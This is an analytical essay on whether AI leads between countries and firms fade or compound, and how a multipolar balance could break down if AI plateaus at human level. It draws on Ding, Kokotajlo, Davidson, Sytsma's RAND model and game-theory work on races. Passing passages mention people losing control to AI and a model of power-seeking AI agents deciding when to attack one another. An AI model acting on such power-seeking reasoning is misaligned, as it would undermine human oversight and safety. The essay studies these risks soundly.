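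History may well not repeat itself so closely. Three industrial revolutions are very few cases, and historians can usually explain each in more than one way. Economic growth also isn't the same as military power, and a country that is better at spreading technology through its economy could lose a short war before that advantage took effect.

Another objection is that human-level AI could install itself. Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electricity, partly because owners had to redesign their buildings and train workers. AI as good as a skilled engineer could write the software that connects it to a company's records, rewrite the procedures and teach the staff. Ding's explanation relies on a large supply of people with ordinary technical skills. Human-level AI would supply those skills to anyone with chips, so the skills that gave America its advantage over Germany might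 matter little.

I think this objection casts more doubt on Ding's timetable than on his conclusion. AI can redesign a hospital's procedures in an afternoon, but doctors still have to accept them, insurers have to pay for them, and someone has to be liable if a patient dies.

 If AI removes the shortage of skills, these slower steps will account for more of the delay, and they vary a lot between countries.

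### Economic and political systems return as deployment

The useful size of an AI workforce is the number of workers multiplied by the share doing something valuable. On the figures above, the United States could run about seven times as many AI workers as China. If China put twice as large a share to good use, the American advantage would fall to a factor of 3.6. China would need a share about seven times as large to catch up through better use alone, which is hard to imagine between two competent economies. The number of chips therefore probably matters more than deployment in the near term. But deployment could easily decide the result between two countries or companies with similar numbers of chips, such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

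The number of chips a country has depends partly on its economic and political systems. A country gets more of them if its investors will risk hundreds of billions of dollars, its local authorities approve power lines quickly, and its allies cooperate on export controls. Some of the American lead has other causes, including the expertise that Nvidia and its suppliers have built up over decades, which a better-governed rival couldn't match in a few years.

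Rivals with equally able AI systems would compete mostly on things other than AI capabilities. Capabilities would matter most where a narrow or brief lead is enough, as with a secret flaw in encryption. Elsewhere, economic and political systems would still matter a great deal, though for different qualities than before. Central planning failed in the 20th century partly because planners couldn't process enough information. Millions of AI planners might ease that problem, but they wouldn't make local officials report honestly or make a ruler listen. In democracies, voters who expect to lose their jobs to AI can elect a government that restricts it. A country that shared the gains widely might deploy AI faster because fewer people would have a reason to resist.

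It isn't clear whether China or the United States would deploy AI better. China's daily token use grew about 1,400-fold between early 2024 and March 2026, so adoption was very rapid, but token use doesn't measure whether the work was worth doing. Ding favors the United States because of its record with earlier technologies. An assessor could learn more by comparing the same job in both countries, for example how long a hospital takes to start using a new AI system, how much of the work the system then does, and whether patients do any better.

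## How to judge whether a lead fades or grows

If the United States can run seven times as many AI workers as China today, it matters a great deal whether that ratio falls to three or grows to fifty over the next 15 years. Followers shrink a lead by copying, but a leader can also use its lead to get further ahead, for example by spending its extra income on more chips. It is hard to judge which effect is stronger. One well-known argument on the subject failed because its author measured the lead in two different ways without noticing.

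### Leads in ideas and leads in time

Kokotajlo (2019) argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that one AI project could gain the power to dominate the world even if AI improved gradually. He accepted the sceptics' premise that the future would resemble the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster, with many competitors who trade and steal ideas. He still gave at least a 30% chance that one project would get far enough ahead to take over.

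His main evidence was military history. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and he thought that several times in the past 300 years the strongest country could have conquered the world as it was 30 years earlier. If progress ran 10 times faster, a three-year lead would give the same advantage as a 30-year lead did then, and at 100 times faster, about four months would be enough. Technology projects often have leads of that length.

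To explain how a lead could last, Kokotajlo imagined projects that can each use their own secret discoveries plus everything public. The project with the most secrets makes discoveries slightly faster than any other, so its stock of secrets grows fastest, even though the rest of the world combined discovers more. He didn't expect leaks and spying to speed up along with research, because humans would still carry them out. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still built its first bomb four years after the United States did.

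A few months later he found the flaw, which he explains in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage). He had confused the number of secret ideas a leader holds with the time a follower needs to catch up. If the leader has 200 ideas that its rival lacks, and the rival gains 100 a year, the lead is two years. If everyone's research speeds up tenfold, the same 200 ideas give a lead of only ten weeks. To stay two years ahead, the leader would need 2,000 secret ideas.

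Kokotajlo compares competing AI projects to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. The same happens to the projects if each keeps all its discoveries secret. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, the effect is like a strong wind pushing both cars. The distance still grows slightly, but the gap in seconds shrinks a lot. A project that produces only a small part of the world's progress would therefore struggle to keep a three-year lead while everything sped up.

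He still thinks a short lead would be enough to dominate, and that such leads are common. He also suggests that a company doing about 30% of the strategically important research at the start could probably dominate. Christiano, who had argued against him, agreed that a major power could pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but didn't think a company could.

A plateau can cause the opposite mistake. If discoveries became ten times slower for everyone, the rival would need 20 years to find those 200 ideas by itself. The lead would be ten times longer in years, but the two systems would differ no more than before.

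### Could one country outgrow the rest?

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson describes two ways a country could come to dominate without attacking anyone. Its economic growth could keep accelerating, or it could take resources that nobody owns yet.

When two economies both grow by 3% a year, the ratio between them never changes. Davidson thinks that AI and robots able to do all human work could change this, because a country could turn its output into more workers, who would produce more output. (He notes that most economists don't expect a large acceleration.) In his simplest version, a country's growth rate is proportional to its output:

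Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k·Y₀·t)

Y₀ is output at the start, t is time and k sets the speed of growth. The larger Y₀ is, the sooner the denominator approaches zero and output rises sharply, so the bigger economy's lead grows.

He gives an example in which the leader starts with an economy 50% larger than the follower's. At 3% growth, the follower needs 14 years to reach the leader's current size. If both countries follow the same accelerating path, the leader stays 14 years ahead. But once output doubles every two years, 14 years is seven doublings, which makes the leader's economy 128 times as large as the follower's.

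Trade weakens this argument. If all the other countries trade with one another, they form the larger economy and outgrow the leader. Forethought's first condition is therefore that the leader, or its trading bloc, produces more than half of world output. The United States produces about a quarter. Davidson thinks AI could raise that to about 70% if US output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, because Britain's share of world output rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900. But Britain started from 1% and took 400 years. On his figures, the United States, the EU, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia already produce 50.5% together, so losing any member would put that bloc below half.

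The second condition is that the leader accepts being poorer for a while. No country can make advanced chips by itself, and Davidson supposes that a sudden end to trade could cut everyone's output to a third of its previous level. An economy that doubled every year would recover from that in about 19 months, which a government that badly wanted dominance might consider a small sacrifice.

Davidson is least sure about the third condition, that the leader must stop others from copying its technology. American AI companies would earn most by selling their services wherever there are factories and workers, and most of those are outside the United States. An American AI might teach German workers to build robots in a German factory, and those robots would build the next generation there. To prevent this, the US government would have to ban many of its own companies' most profitable sales. He thinks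 such a ban could happen if a small group seized power in the United States, or if the United States and its allies set out to leave authoritarian countries behind.

Whether followers can copy the leader's products fast enough to matter seems to depend on how good their own AI is. In a race to superintelligence, copying may be too slow. If only the leader has highly capable AI, it can invent new products faster than human engineers abroad can take them apart, so a robot is obsolete by the time they understand it. This is much less likely if AI plateaus at human level, where followers have AI engineers as good as the leader's. Copying should then be about as fast as inventing, or faster, since the copier starts with a working example.

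Access to a technology doesn't guarantee catching up, though. According to Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), income per person in Mali was about a fifth of Britain's in 1800 and is about a twenty-fifth today, even though industrial technology eventually reached the whole world. One cause of such delays, according to Coefficient Giving's technical note, is that firms automate a task when a machine becomes cheaper than a person, which happens later where labour is cheap. Suppose paying a person to do a task costs $20 in one country and $5 in another. If the cost of using AI falls by three quarters each year, the second country automates the task one year after the first. If the cost halves only every five years, the delay is ten years.

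Another objection is that members might refuse to join a bloc for fear that some of them would later be left behind in the same way. If 51 people out of 100 can band together and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson doubts that this fear would stop a bloc with a shared ideology, or a single country whose government could prevent a breakaway.

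His second mechanism mainly makes an existing lead permanent. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that claimed the resources of the rest of the solar system could keep its advantage even after others matched its technology. It is unclear whether a country with 60% of world output would get 60% of these resources or nearly all of them. The country would also need heavy industry in space, and AI that stopped near human level might take a long time to build it.

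Davidson thinks it unlikely, but surprisingly plausible, that a single company could outgrow the world. It would need a monopoly on frontier AI, and then more physical capital than the roughly $400 trillion everyone else owns. Starting from $1 trillion, it could pass that amount in nine months if its capital doubled every month. He had expected capital to double about once a year soon after human-level AI, which would mean almost nine years. He later became more optimistic about the company's chances, because a burst of software progress might come first. That burst wouldn't happen if AI progress had plateaued, and in a multipolar world the company wouldn't have the monopoly.

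Davidson deliberately leaves military questions aside. Nuclear weapons could still protect a country that the leader had outgrown.

### RAND's model

Sytsma's RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) puts copying and self-reinforcement into one set of equations. RAND defines a decisive economic advantage as an economic lead that reinforces itself until the follower cannot catch up. The term doesn't cover military power, and the leader doesn't need better AI to have such an advantage. In a shorter article with the same title, Sytsma points out that DeepSeek's efficient models narrowed the gap in AI capability without closing the gaps in deployment or infrastructure.

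The model has a leader and a follower. Each gap is the logarithm of the leader's level minus the logarithm of the follower's. A gap of 0 means that they are level, 0.69 means that the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means 100 times as much. The gaps are:

- x, technology quality, or how much each unit of labour produces, whether human or AI
- z, deployment, or how much AI labour each economy uses
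- h, hardware capacity, or how much AI each side's chips, data centres and power can run
- κ, ordinary capital per worker
- y, income per person

Each side's deployment is ln(1 + ηa), where a is the number of AI workers per human worker and η is one AI worker's output relative to a human worker's. If η is 1, a leader with three AI workers per human worker and a follower with one have a deployment gap of ln 4 − ln 2, or about 0.69.

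The income gap combines the others:

y = α·κ + (1 − α)·(x + z)

Here α is capital's share of income. With "fast capital", investment responds immediately to differences in productivity. If both sides also pay the same for capital, κ equals x + z, so y does too. With "slow capital", κ moves gradually towards y at a rate that depends on δ, the share of capital that wears out each year.

Three equations give the yearly change in the main gaps:

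change in x = φ + λ_x·x + β·min(z, h)

change in z = ξ + ρ·x + λ_z·z − τ·max(z − h, 0)

change in h = ψ + μ·y + λ_h·h

The term min(z, h) means that an economy learns only from AI it has the hardware to run. The term max(z − h, 0) is zero while hardware is plentiful and pulls deployment back when the deployment gap exceeds the hardware gap.

| Symbol | Meaning | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
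| λ_x | How fast the quality gap closes by itself (negative) or feeds itself (positive) | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| λ_z | The same for deployment | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λ_h | The same for hardware | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β | How much using AI improves technology | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | How much better technology increases the use of AI | 0 to 1 |
| μ | How much extra income adds to hardware | 0.003 to 0.10 |
| τ | How strongly a hardware shortage holds back deployment | 0.1 to 0.9 |
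| φ, ξ, ψ | The leader's temporary head start in quality, deployment and hardware | 0 to 1 each |
| η | Output of one AI worker relative to a human | 1 to 16 |
| α | Capital's share of income | 0.3 |
| δ | Share of capital that wears out each year | 0.07 to 0.12 |

Sytsma based some of these ranges on data, but he had none for β and ρ. He took λ_z from the spread of smartphones and λ_h from the time it takes to build chip factories and data centres. The top of the range for λ_x rests on several guesses. AI software now improves at a logarithmic rate of about 1.4 a year, which means doubling every six months. He supposes that automated research makes this four times as fast, that half of the extra progress matters for the wider economy, and that a quarter of that stays with the leader. The top of the range is therefore 3 × 1.4 × 0.5 × 0.25, or about 0.5.

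### When the gaps close

Once the head start is over, φ, ξ and ψ are zero. If hardware is plentiful and capital is fast, the gaps close only if both of these conditions hold:

λ_x + λ_z < 0

λ_x·λ_z > β·ρ

The first condition fails if advances in the technology speed up further advances strongly enough, as in an intelligence explosion. The second depends on how copying compares with what Sytsma calls the development flywheel, in which using AI improves the technology and better technology leads to more use.

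Suppose λ_x and λ_z are both −0.14, so that without feedback each gap would halve about every five years. The gaps eventually close if β·ρ is less than λ_x·λ_z, which is 0.0196, and grow if it is more. When β and ρ are equal, the tipping point is therefore 0.14. If both are 0.10, β·ρ is 0.01 and the gaps eventually shrink at 0.14 − 0.10 = 0.04 a year, halving about every 17 years. If both are 0.20, β·ρ is 0.04 and the gaps grow at 0.06 a year, doubling about every 12 years.

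Because the gaps are logarithms, doubling a gap squares the ratio. A leader twice as rich as its follower would be four times as rich after 12 years and 16 times as rich after 24. If the gaps close instead, the leader would still be 1.4 times as rich after 17 years. Slow capital delays both outcomes but doesn't change which one happens.

Hardware shortages change the conditions. A leader can then deploy more AI only by building more hardware, so the feedback runs through money. Income pays for hardware, which runs more AI, which improves technology and raises income again. With fast capital, the gaps grow if:

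β·μ > λ_x·(λ_h + μ)

In one of Sytsma's illustrative cases, the "stable gap", all three λs are −0.15, β is 0.2, ρ is 0.4 and μ is 0.05. With plentiful hardware, the gaps would grow, because β·ρ is 0.08 and λ_x·λ_z is 0.0225. When hardware is short, β·μ is 0.01, below the threshold of 0.015, so the gaps close slowly, halving about every 32 years. A chip shortage can therefore shrink a lead that would otherwise grow. But if the leader reinvested twice as heavily, with μ at 0.10, the gaps would double about every 14 years despite the shortage, a pathway Sytsma calls a hardware moat.

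### The same model at a plateau

Sytsma doesn't study a world in which both sides' AI has stopped improving at the same level. His equations can be simplified to cover it, though the simplification here is not his. Set the quality gap x to zero and keep it there. Assume that hardware limits deployment and that the income gap tracks the hardware gap, so that y equals h. The last equation then becomes:

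change in h = (μ + λ_h)·h

The lead grows if reinvestment adds to the hardware gap faster than the follower closes it. Suppose the AI on both sides stays equally capable, λ_h is −0.10, and the gap is measured as the logarithm of the hardware ratio. If μ is 0.05, the gap shrinks by 5% a year and halves about every 14 years, so a seven-to-one lead in hardware would fall to about 2.6 to one in that time. If μ is 0.15, the gap grows by 5% a year and doubles about every 14 years, so the same lead would rise to 49 to one.

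The weakest assumption is that income tracks hardware. The United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China, but on Davidson's figures its economy is only about a quarter larger. People still do most of the work, so extra AI workers make less difference. If humans and AI contributed equal labour, 1% more AI workers would add only about 0.5% to the total. The income gap would then be roughly half the hardware gap, and the rate of change would be 0.5μ + λ_h. With μ at 0.15 and λ_h at −0.10, the rate is −0.025, so the lead would shrink instead of growing. Reinvestment is therefore most dangerous to a balance of power after AI has taken over most work, which could happen years after it becomes capable of doing so.

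Keeping x at zero is also a strong assumption, because x covers all technology, not only AI. Human-level AI researchers could keep inventing better batteries and machine tools after AI had stopped improving. The side with more AI researchers would probably invent more, and if it kept the results secret, a quality gap would open again.

### What the simulations found

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times, simulating 20 years in each run. He gave the leader a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, with either fast or slow capital, and ran each combination 500 times. For every run, he drew the uncertain constants independently from the ranges above, with each value in a range equally likely. After the head start, the leader's outside advantages faded away.

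| Head start | Capital | Gap closes | Gap grows but stays under 100-fold | Gap reaches 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Fast | 20.4% | 33.8% | 45.8% |
| 3 months | Slow | 23.6% | 37.6% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | Fast | 20.2% | 27.0% | 52.8% |
| 6 months | Slow | 22.2% | 33.0% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | Fast | 20.6% | 22.8% | 56.6% |
| 12 months | Slow | 20.0% | 34.4% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | Fast | 21.6% | 16.4% | 62.0% |
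| 24 months | Slow | 20.2% | 21.4% | 58.4% |

About half of all runs reached a 100-fold income gap after 20 years, which means the leader's economy grew about 26 percentage points faster than the follower's every year. A longer head start hardly affected whether the gap closed, but it made extreme gaps more common. In the runs where the gap was growing but stayed under 100-fold, the lead still counts as decisive in Sytsma's sense, though the leader was on average only about 30% richer after 20 years.

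These shares shouldn't be read as probabilities, because Sytsma's range for λ_x guaranteed that the gap would grow in most runs. He drew λ_x evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about 62% of runs had a positive value, and within his ranges any positive λ_x makes the gap grow. His ranges for β and ρ also make a growing gap more likely. With both λs at −0.14 and plentiful hardware, about 90% of random draws of β and ρ would give a growing gap.

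Of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 1,942 had a positive λ_x, meaning better technology sped up its own improvement. Another 80 came from reinvestment in hardware, and only two from the development flywheel. The flywheel is a rare cause partly because a leader that deploys AI quickly soon runs short of hardware.

For a plateau, the relevant runs are those in which technology doesn't improve itself. Of what should have been about 1,500 such runs, 82 (roughly 5%) reached 100-fold, and the gap closed in somewhat more than half. If using AI didn't improve technology either (β = 0), no combination of values within Sytsma's ranges would make the gap grow, because μ is at most 0.10 and λ_h is at most −0.10.

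That result depends on the upper limit for μ. Sytsma chose 0.10 to represent an economy that spends 10% of its annual output on AI infrastructure, comparable to a wartime effort. The example above, with μ at 0.15, is outside the range he simulated, although he uses that value in one of his illustrative cases. Spending 15% of output on AI infrastructure would be extraordinary today, but much less so in an economy where AI did most of the work and chips were the main constraint on growth.

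Extreme gaps also took longer to develop without self-improving technology. *Decisive Economic Advantage* gives a median of about 14.5 years to reach a 100-fold gap through deployment and investment, compared with about 10 years with an intelligence explosion. Some runs with an intelligence explosion reached that gap in only three years.

### Acting early

Sytsma then tested what a follower could do. He took the runs that had reached 100-fold and changed some of the constants from the point where the leader was five times as rich.

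One response, "full-stack denial", represents restrictions on the leader's advanced chips and supply chains. Its medium version cuts β and μ by a fifth, raises τ by 40%, and lowers λ_x by 0.04 and λ_h by 0.02. The other, "ecosystem containment", represents technical standards and purchasing rules that keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets. Its medium version cuts β by a tenth and ρ by a fifth, and lowers λ_z by 0.02. For both responses, the changes are half as large in the weak version and one and a half times as large in the strong version.

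| What drives the gap | Response | Weak | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-improving technology | Full-stack denial | 3.0% | 6.2% | 11.5% |
| Self-improving technology | Ecosystem containment | 0.3% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| Deployment and investment | Full-stack denial | 30.1% | 67.5% | 92.8% |
| Deployment and investment | Ecosystem containment | 9.6% | 14.5% | 19.3% |

The percentages are the share of runs that no longer reached a 100-fold gap by year 20. This is a low bar, since a run counts as a success even if the leader ended up 60 times as rich as the follower. In the runs that still reached a 100-fold gap, strong denial delayed it by 6.9 years on average if deployment and investment were driving the gap, but by only 1.3 years if technology was improving itself.

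Denial works poorly against self-improving technology partly because Sytsma assumes it has only a small effect there. Lowering λ_x by 0.04 can't achieve much in a run where λ_x is 0.3. It is also unclear who could carry out full-stack denial. The follower would need control over something the leader can't easily replace, but at present it is mostly the leader, the United States, that restricts its rival's access to chips. A group of middle powers that included the Netherlands and Japan might have that kind of control over part of the supply chain.

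Acting sooner helped against self-improving technology. Strong denial prevented a 100-fold gap about 25% of the time if it began early, twice as often as when it began at a fivefold gap. Sytsma goes further and says that weaker action taken earlier consistently beats stronger action taken later. His results for deployment and investment fit this less well, because strong denial worked in 93% of those runs even when it began at a fivefold gap, and starting earlier added little. A follower facing a lead from deployment and investment at a plateau might therefore have time to gather evidence, if it could then act forcefully.

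Early on, the size of the gap doesn't show whether a lead will fade or grow, so a follower would need time to measure the feedback itself. When Sytsma gave four very different economies the same six-month head start, their gaps followed the same path until the head start ended. Only then did some gaps close while others kept growing. A follower that restricted trade in response to every early lead would often do so needlessly, while one that waited for a large gap could sometimes act too late.

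### What the model leaves out

Sytsma presents the model as a way to find which conditions make leads grow, not as a forecast. Several of its simplifications matter for a multipolar world.

The model has only two sides, and they don't trade goods or services. Davidson's point about trading blocs applies here, since several followers that traded with one another could together have more income and hardware than the leader. They could also buy the leader's AI and use it to catch up. The model includes such effects only indirectly, through the rates at which gaps close.

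Those rates also stay the same however large the gap becomes, so gaps can grow without limit. In practice, a follower that is far behind has more to copy. Sytsma notes that if catching up got easier as the gap widened, fewer leads would run away, and those that did would level off at some very large size. A 100-fold gap is therefore best read as a sign of strong feedback.

Income in the model is per person. China has about four times as many people as the United States, so an American lead of four to one in income per person would leave the two economies equal in total size. Total income usually matters more than income per person for buying chips or weapons.

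Sytsma also assumes that AI can replace human labour completely. In an appendix he relaxes this assumption and concludes that a lead could still become decisive, though probably on a different timescale. He doesn't test two other assumptions, that firms deploy AI efficiently and that it never escapes control. A leader that deployed AI fastest might also have the worst accidents, and could lose its lead because of them. His robustness checks mostly vary the numbers, for example by changing the constants in his illustrative cases by 20%. This tests whether small changes in the numbers would alter his results, but not whether his equations are right.

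### What to watch

Sytsma recommends tracking how fast each side deploys AI, how heavily it reinvests in hardware and how much its AI improves through use. His equations suggest a few more indicators.

| Indicator | Constant | Sign that the lead is feeding on itself |
|---|---|---|
| Time rivals take to match a new method | λ_x | The time gets longer |
| Improvement from use | β | Systems with more users improve faster than rivals with similar training |
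| New uses of AI after a better model appears | ρ | The leader's firms expand their use much more than the follower's |
| Share of extra income spent on chips, power and data centres | μ | The leader's share rises and the follower's doesn't |
| Time the follower needs to build data centres and chip factories | λ_h | Delays get longer |
| Waiting lists and idle chips | Whether hardware limits deployment | The follower has waiting lists while the leader has chips to spare |

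Tokens are already in short supply, so hardware seems to limit deployment in late 2026. This makes μ and λ_h the most important constants to estimate for now.

The deployment gap is harder to measure, but economists have started trying. Conversable Economist's *AI and Future Growth* (2026) describes a Brookings paper by Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and colleagues on why the United States gains more from AI than Europe does. They point to much higher American investment in information and communications technology. If earlier investment of that kind explains most of the difference, Europe could narrow it by investing more. A gap that grew because American AI was learning from its users would be worse for Europe.

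We can use the chip figures to estimate roughly whether a hardware lead is growing. If the American lead over China went from seven to one to eight to one in a year, the gap in logarithms would rise from 1.95 to 2.08, or by about 7%. If the lead fell to six to one instead, the logarithmic gap would shrink by about 8%. Several years of such figures would give an estimate of μ + λ_h, as long as income tracked hardware and nothing else affected the gap.

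However, export controls are affecting the gap. If it widens because Washington blocks chip sales, it isn't self-reinforcing and might shrink if the rules changed. Comparing the United States with Europe would help separate the effects of export controls from those of reinvestment, because European companies can buy most of the same chips. If the American lead over Europe also kept growing year after year, reinvestment would be a much more likely explanation than export controls.

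## How the balance could break down

The balance could break down even if no power's lead compounds and several powers are still roughly equal ten years after AI reaches human level. This could happen in four ways. AI might start improving again, and one power might reach superintelligence first. A government that expected to fall behind might attack while it still could. A small group might use AI to seize control of one of the states. Or people might slowly lose control of every state and firm, without a war or a coup.

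### If AI starts improving again

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considered the possibility that a first transition could leave several powers with machines of about human ability, and that a second transition, to superintelligence, could still give one of them a decisive strategic advantage. If the balance survived the first transition, that would be little evidence that it could survive the second.

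The danger to the balance depends partly on what caused the plateau. If AI had stopped improving for lack of chips or electricity, everyone would see the new factories and power stations being built, and several powers would probably resume progress at about the same time. If researchers had lacked a method, one laboratory might find it first and keep it secret. That laboratory would also have far better hardware than when the plateau began. If compute per dollar kept growing 1.5-fold a year, the same budget would buy nearly 60 times as much after ten years.

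Rivals would then have to rediscover the method or steal it. The academic team that came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 took about seven months, while in Plan A's default scenario AI goes from top-expert level to superintelligence in two months. At those speeds, the first laboratory would reach superintelligence before its rivals had reproduced the method. But the two months are only a forecast, and that progress might take years.

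Early signs of a breakdown would include a developer moving chips from paying customers to research, or its senior researchers suddenly saying less in public. Stronger evidence would be AI completing research tasks that every system had failed at for years.

Equally able AI researchers would probably make the same discovery at about the same time, which is one reason for optimism. OpenAI reportedly replicated Anthropic's discovery about elliptic-curve cryptography within a month or two. This would keep leads short, but even a short lead could be decisive if the leader's AI improved enough before rivals caught up.

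### Dominance or disaster

One group of forecasters has tried to work out how a race among superpowers would end if governments didn't coordinate. They think this is easier to predict than most of politics, because access to the best AI would determine almost everything else. Once AI does most AI research, the country with the best AI also improves it fastest, so its lead can only grow. They see three possible endings: one country gains a decisive strategic advantage over all the others, people permanently lose control to AI (and perhaps die out), or a losing country attacks and starts a war between major powers.

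If the losing side can follow or predict the leader's research, it will realise at some point that waiting means total defeat, and will probably attack. If it can't, the race goes on until one side wins or loses control of its AI. Middle powers could side with a superpower and hope it wins, which the forecasters call the "Vassal's Wager". But even if that superpower won, it could later violate its ally's sovereignty, and the ally would have no recourse.

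The forecasters concede that their predictions become much less certain if AI levels off before it can automate its own research. If AI leveled off at human level, it could do much of the research, but the research would no longer produce much better AI. That would also undermine their argument, which depends on a lead that grows by itself. A losing government would face no deadline and could improve its position by buying chips or using AI better. The forecasters still see dangers in weaker AI, including weapons that undermine nuclear deterrence, mass manipulation and extreme concentrations of power.

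Their three endings also depend on the assumption that governments don't coordinate. Researchers at RAND have used game theory to ask when they would.

### When rivals would hold back

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, modelled two countries that each choose between a baseline pace of development and a faster one with less attention to risk. Exactly one country gets AGI first. It gains A, and the other gains B. If only one country accelerates, the cautious one still comes first with probability x, which is less than a half. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c, which covers accidents, misuse and conflict. Accelerating against a cautious rival pays if:

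(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

The same reasoning applies at a plateau, where the prize would be the next breakthrough. If A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.3, the left side is 16. The table gives one country's expected payoff for two values of c (the numbers are illustrative).

| Shared cost | The country's choice | Rival holds back | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| c = 10 | Hold back | 60 | 34 |
| c = 10 | Accelerate | 66 | 50 |
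| c = 25 | Hold back | 60 | 19 |
| c = 25 | Accelerate | 51 | 35 |

When c is 10, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by accelerating whatever its rival does, so both accelerate and get 50, although each would have got 60 if both had held back. When c is 25, a country does best by copying its rival, so mutual restraint is stable if each believes the other is holding back. Inspection is valuable in this case because a government that suspects its rival of accelerating will accelerate too.

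Restraint is easier when rivals can catch up quickly. If the loser could copy the breakthrough within months, B might be 70 instead of 20. The left side would then fall to 6, and a shared cost of 10 would be enough to make restraint stable.

Abraham and colleagues also let the game run for many rounds. In each round there is a probability p that nobody makes the breakthrough. If both countries hold back, each earns an interim return C, while a country that accelerates alone earns F. If each country sticks to one pace throughout, restraint is stable when:

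((1 − p) / p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) < C − F

With A at 100, B at 20 and c at 10, the second bracket is 6. If p is 0.5, holding back has to earn at least 6 more per round than accelerating. If p is 0.95, as it might be during a long plateau, 0.3 more is enough. When a breakthrough is unlikely, the choice depends on whether accelerating earns more than holding back in the meantime. It might earn less if the extra research kept failing and the chips could have served customers, but it might well earn more if the research produced cheaper models.

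Root (2026) is more pessimistic in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*. In Root's simplest game, the United States and China would both grow fastest by cooperating, but each has an incentive to sabotage the other, so both do. Root then adds repeated rounds, pre-emptive strikes and "wonder weapons" that come with a breakthrough, and each addition makes the rivalry less stable. Conditions for cooperation can appear once the model includes dangers that accumulate for both sides, such as misuse and misalignment.

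The two models seem to conflict on the effect of repetition, which makes restraint possible in Abraham and colleagues' model but makes matters worse in Root's. Repetition generally helps only if a country that has been cheated can still retaliate in the next round, and a wonder weapon could prevent that.

Both models have two players, but with five powers, any one of them could impose the shared cost on the rest by accelerating, so restraint would require all five governments to trust one another. If a plateau at human-level AI lasted ten years without a disaster, governments might also grow careless, conclude that c was small, and race as soon as progress resumed.

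### Attacking before a rival gets ahead

States have sometimes started wars because they feared a rival's future strength. In 1914 some German leaders wanted to fight Russia before it finished expanding its army and railways, which they expected by about 1917. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) ask whether governments would do the same over AI.

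The threat of sabotage might not keep rival AI programmes in check. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme, and bombing data centres in the United States or China would mean attacking a nuclear power over something that looked harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a government might take a similar risk if it could see a rival's AI improving explosively. A crisis over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, would be more likely to turn into war during an AI race.

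Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles. Two governments could therefore both believe they would win a war. One might enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already broken into its command systems. Governments might also hand more decisions to AI to save time, perhaps even the decision to launch nuclear weapons, which the Soviet "dead hand" system partly automated.

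The political scientist James Fearon doubts that AI could take away a nuclear power's ability to retaliate. Rendall and colleagues cite his paper in RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) for the view that countermeasures could defeat even a superintelligence's attempts to disarm an opponent. They reply that a government could still be quick to fire in a crisis if it wrongly feared a disarming strike. That seems right, and it applies to human-level AI as well, because a government could have this fear even if no superintelligence existed.

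Timing matters too. In a draft paper on what they call the "polarity problem", the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model two AI agents, one of which got started first. The leader's attack succeeds if:

attack time < lag + defence time

The laggard's attack succeeds if:

lag + attack time < defence time

The same arithmetic applies to states as to power-seeking AIs. Suppose an attack takes six months to prepare and a defence takes four. If the follower is five months behind, its defence won't be ready until month nine, so the leader can attack first. If it is only one month behind, its defence will be ready in month five, before the leader can attack. A plateau in AI progress that closed the lag would therefore protect the follower. But if the defence took six years, as replacing weak encryption might, closing the lag would let either side strike successfully, and each would have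 to worry about the other striking first.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect agents to attack in most cases unless failure carries a heavy penalty, and few penalties are heavier than nuclear retaliation. They also find that attacks become less attractive when there are more rivals to defeat and when nobody knows who is ahead. The finding about uncertainty is in tension with Rendall and colleagues' worry about it. Uncertainty deters a cautious government that thinks it may be behind but tempts an overconfident one to attack, and both kinds of government have been common in history.

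If AI capabilities plateaued, a government would mostly fear falling behind in chips, factories or income. Those gaps grow slowly enough to leave time for negotiation, though a slow shift in power can also convince a government that it must act before a certain date, as happened in 1914.

Warning signs would include governments naming a level of AI they wouldn't allow a rival to reach, unexplained failures in rivals' training runs, and companies moving data centres underground. Military planning is harder to interpret. CNAS advises Washington to run an exercise on when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and to prepare to steal the technology if China gets it first. If a Chinese institute gave Beijing the same advice about the United States, Washington would probably treat it as a threat.

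Beliefs about first-mover advantage could matter as much as the facts, as they did in RAND's exercises. Predd and colleagues report that participants wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether such an advantage would last. At a plateau it often wouldn't, and an agency that could show this convincingly might prevent a war.

### Can threats of sabotage keep the peace?

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* that threats of sabotage could deter rivals without any treaty. If one state tried to dominate the world through AI, others would sabotage it, first with hidden cyberattacks and, in the extreme case, by bombing its data centres. Knowing this, no state would try. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the situation between the leading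 powers.

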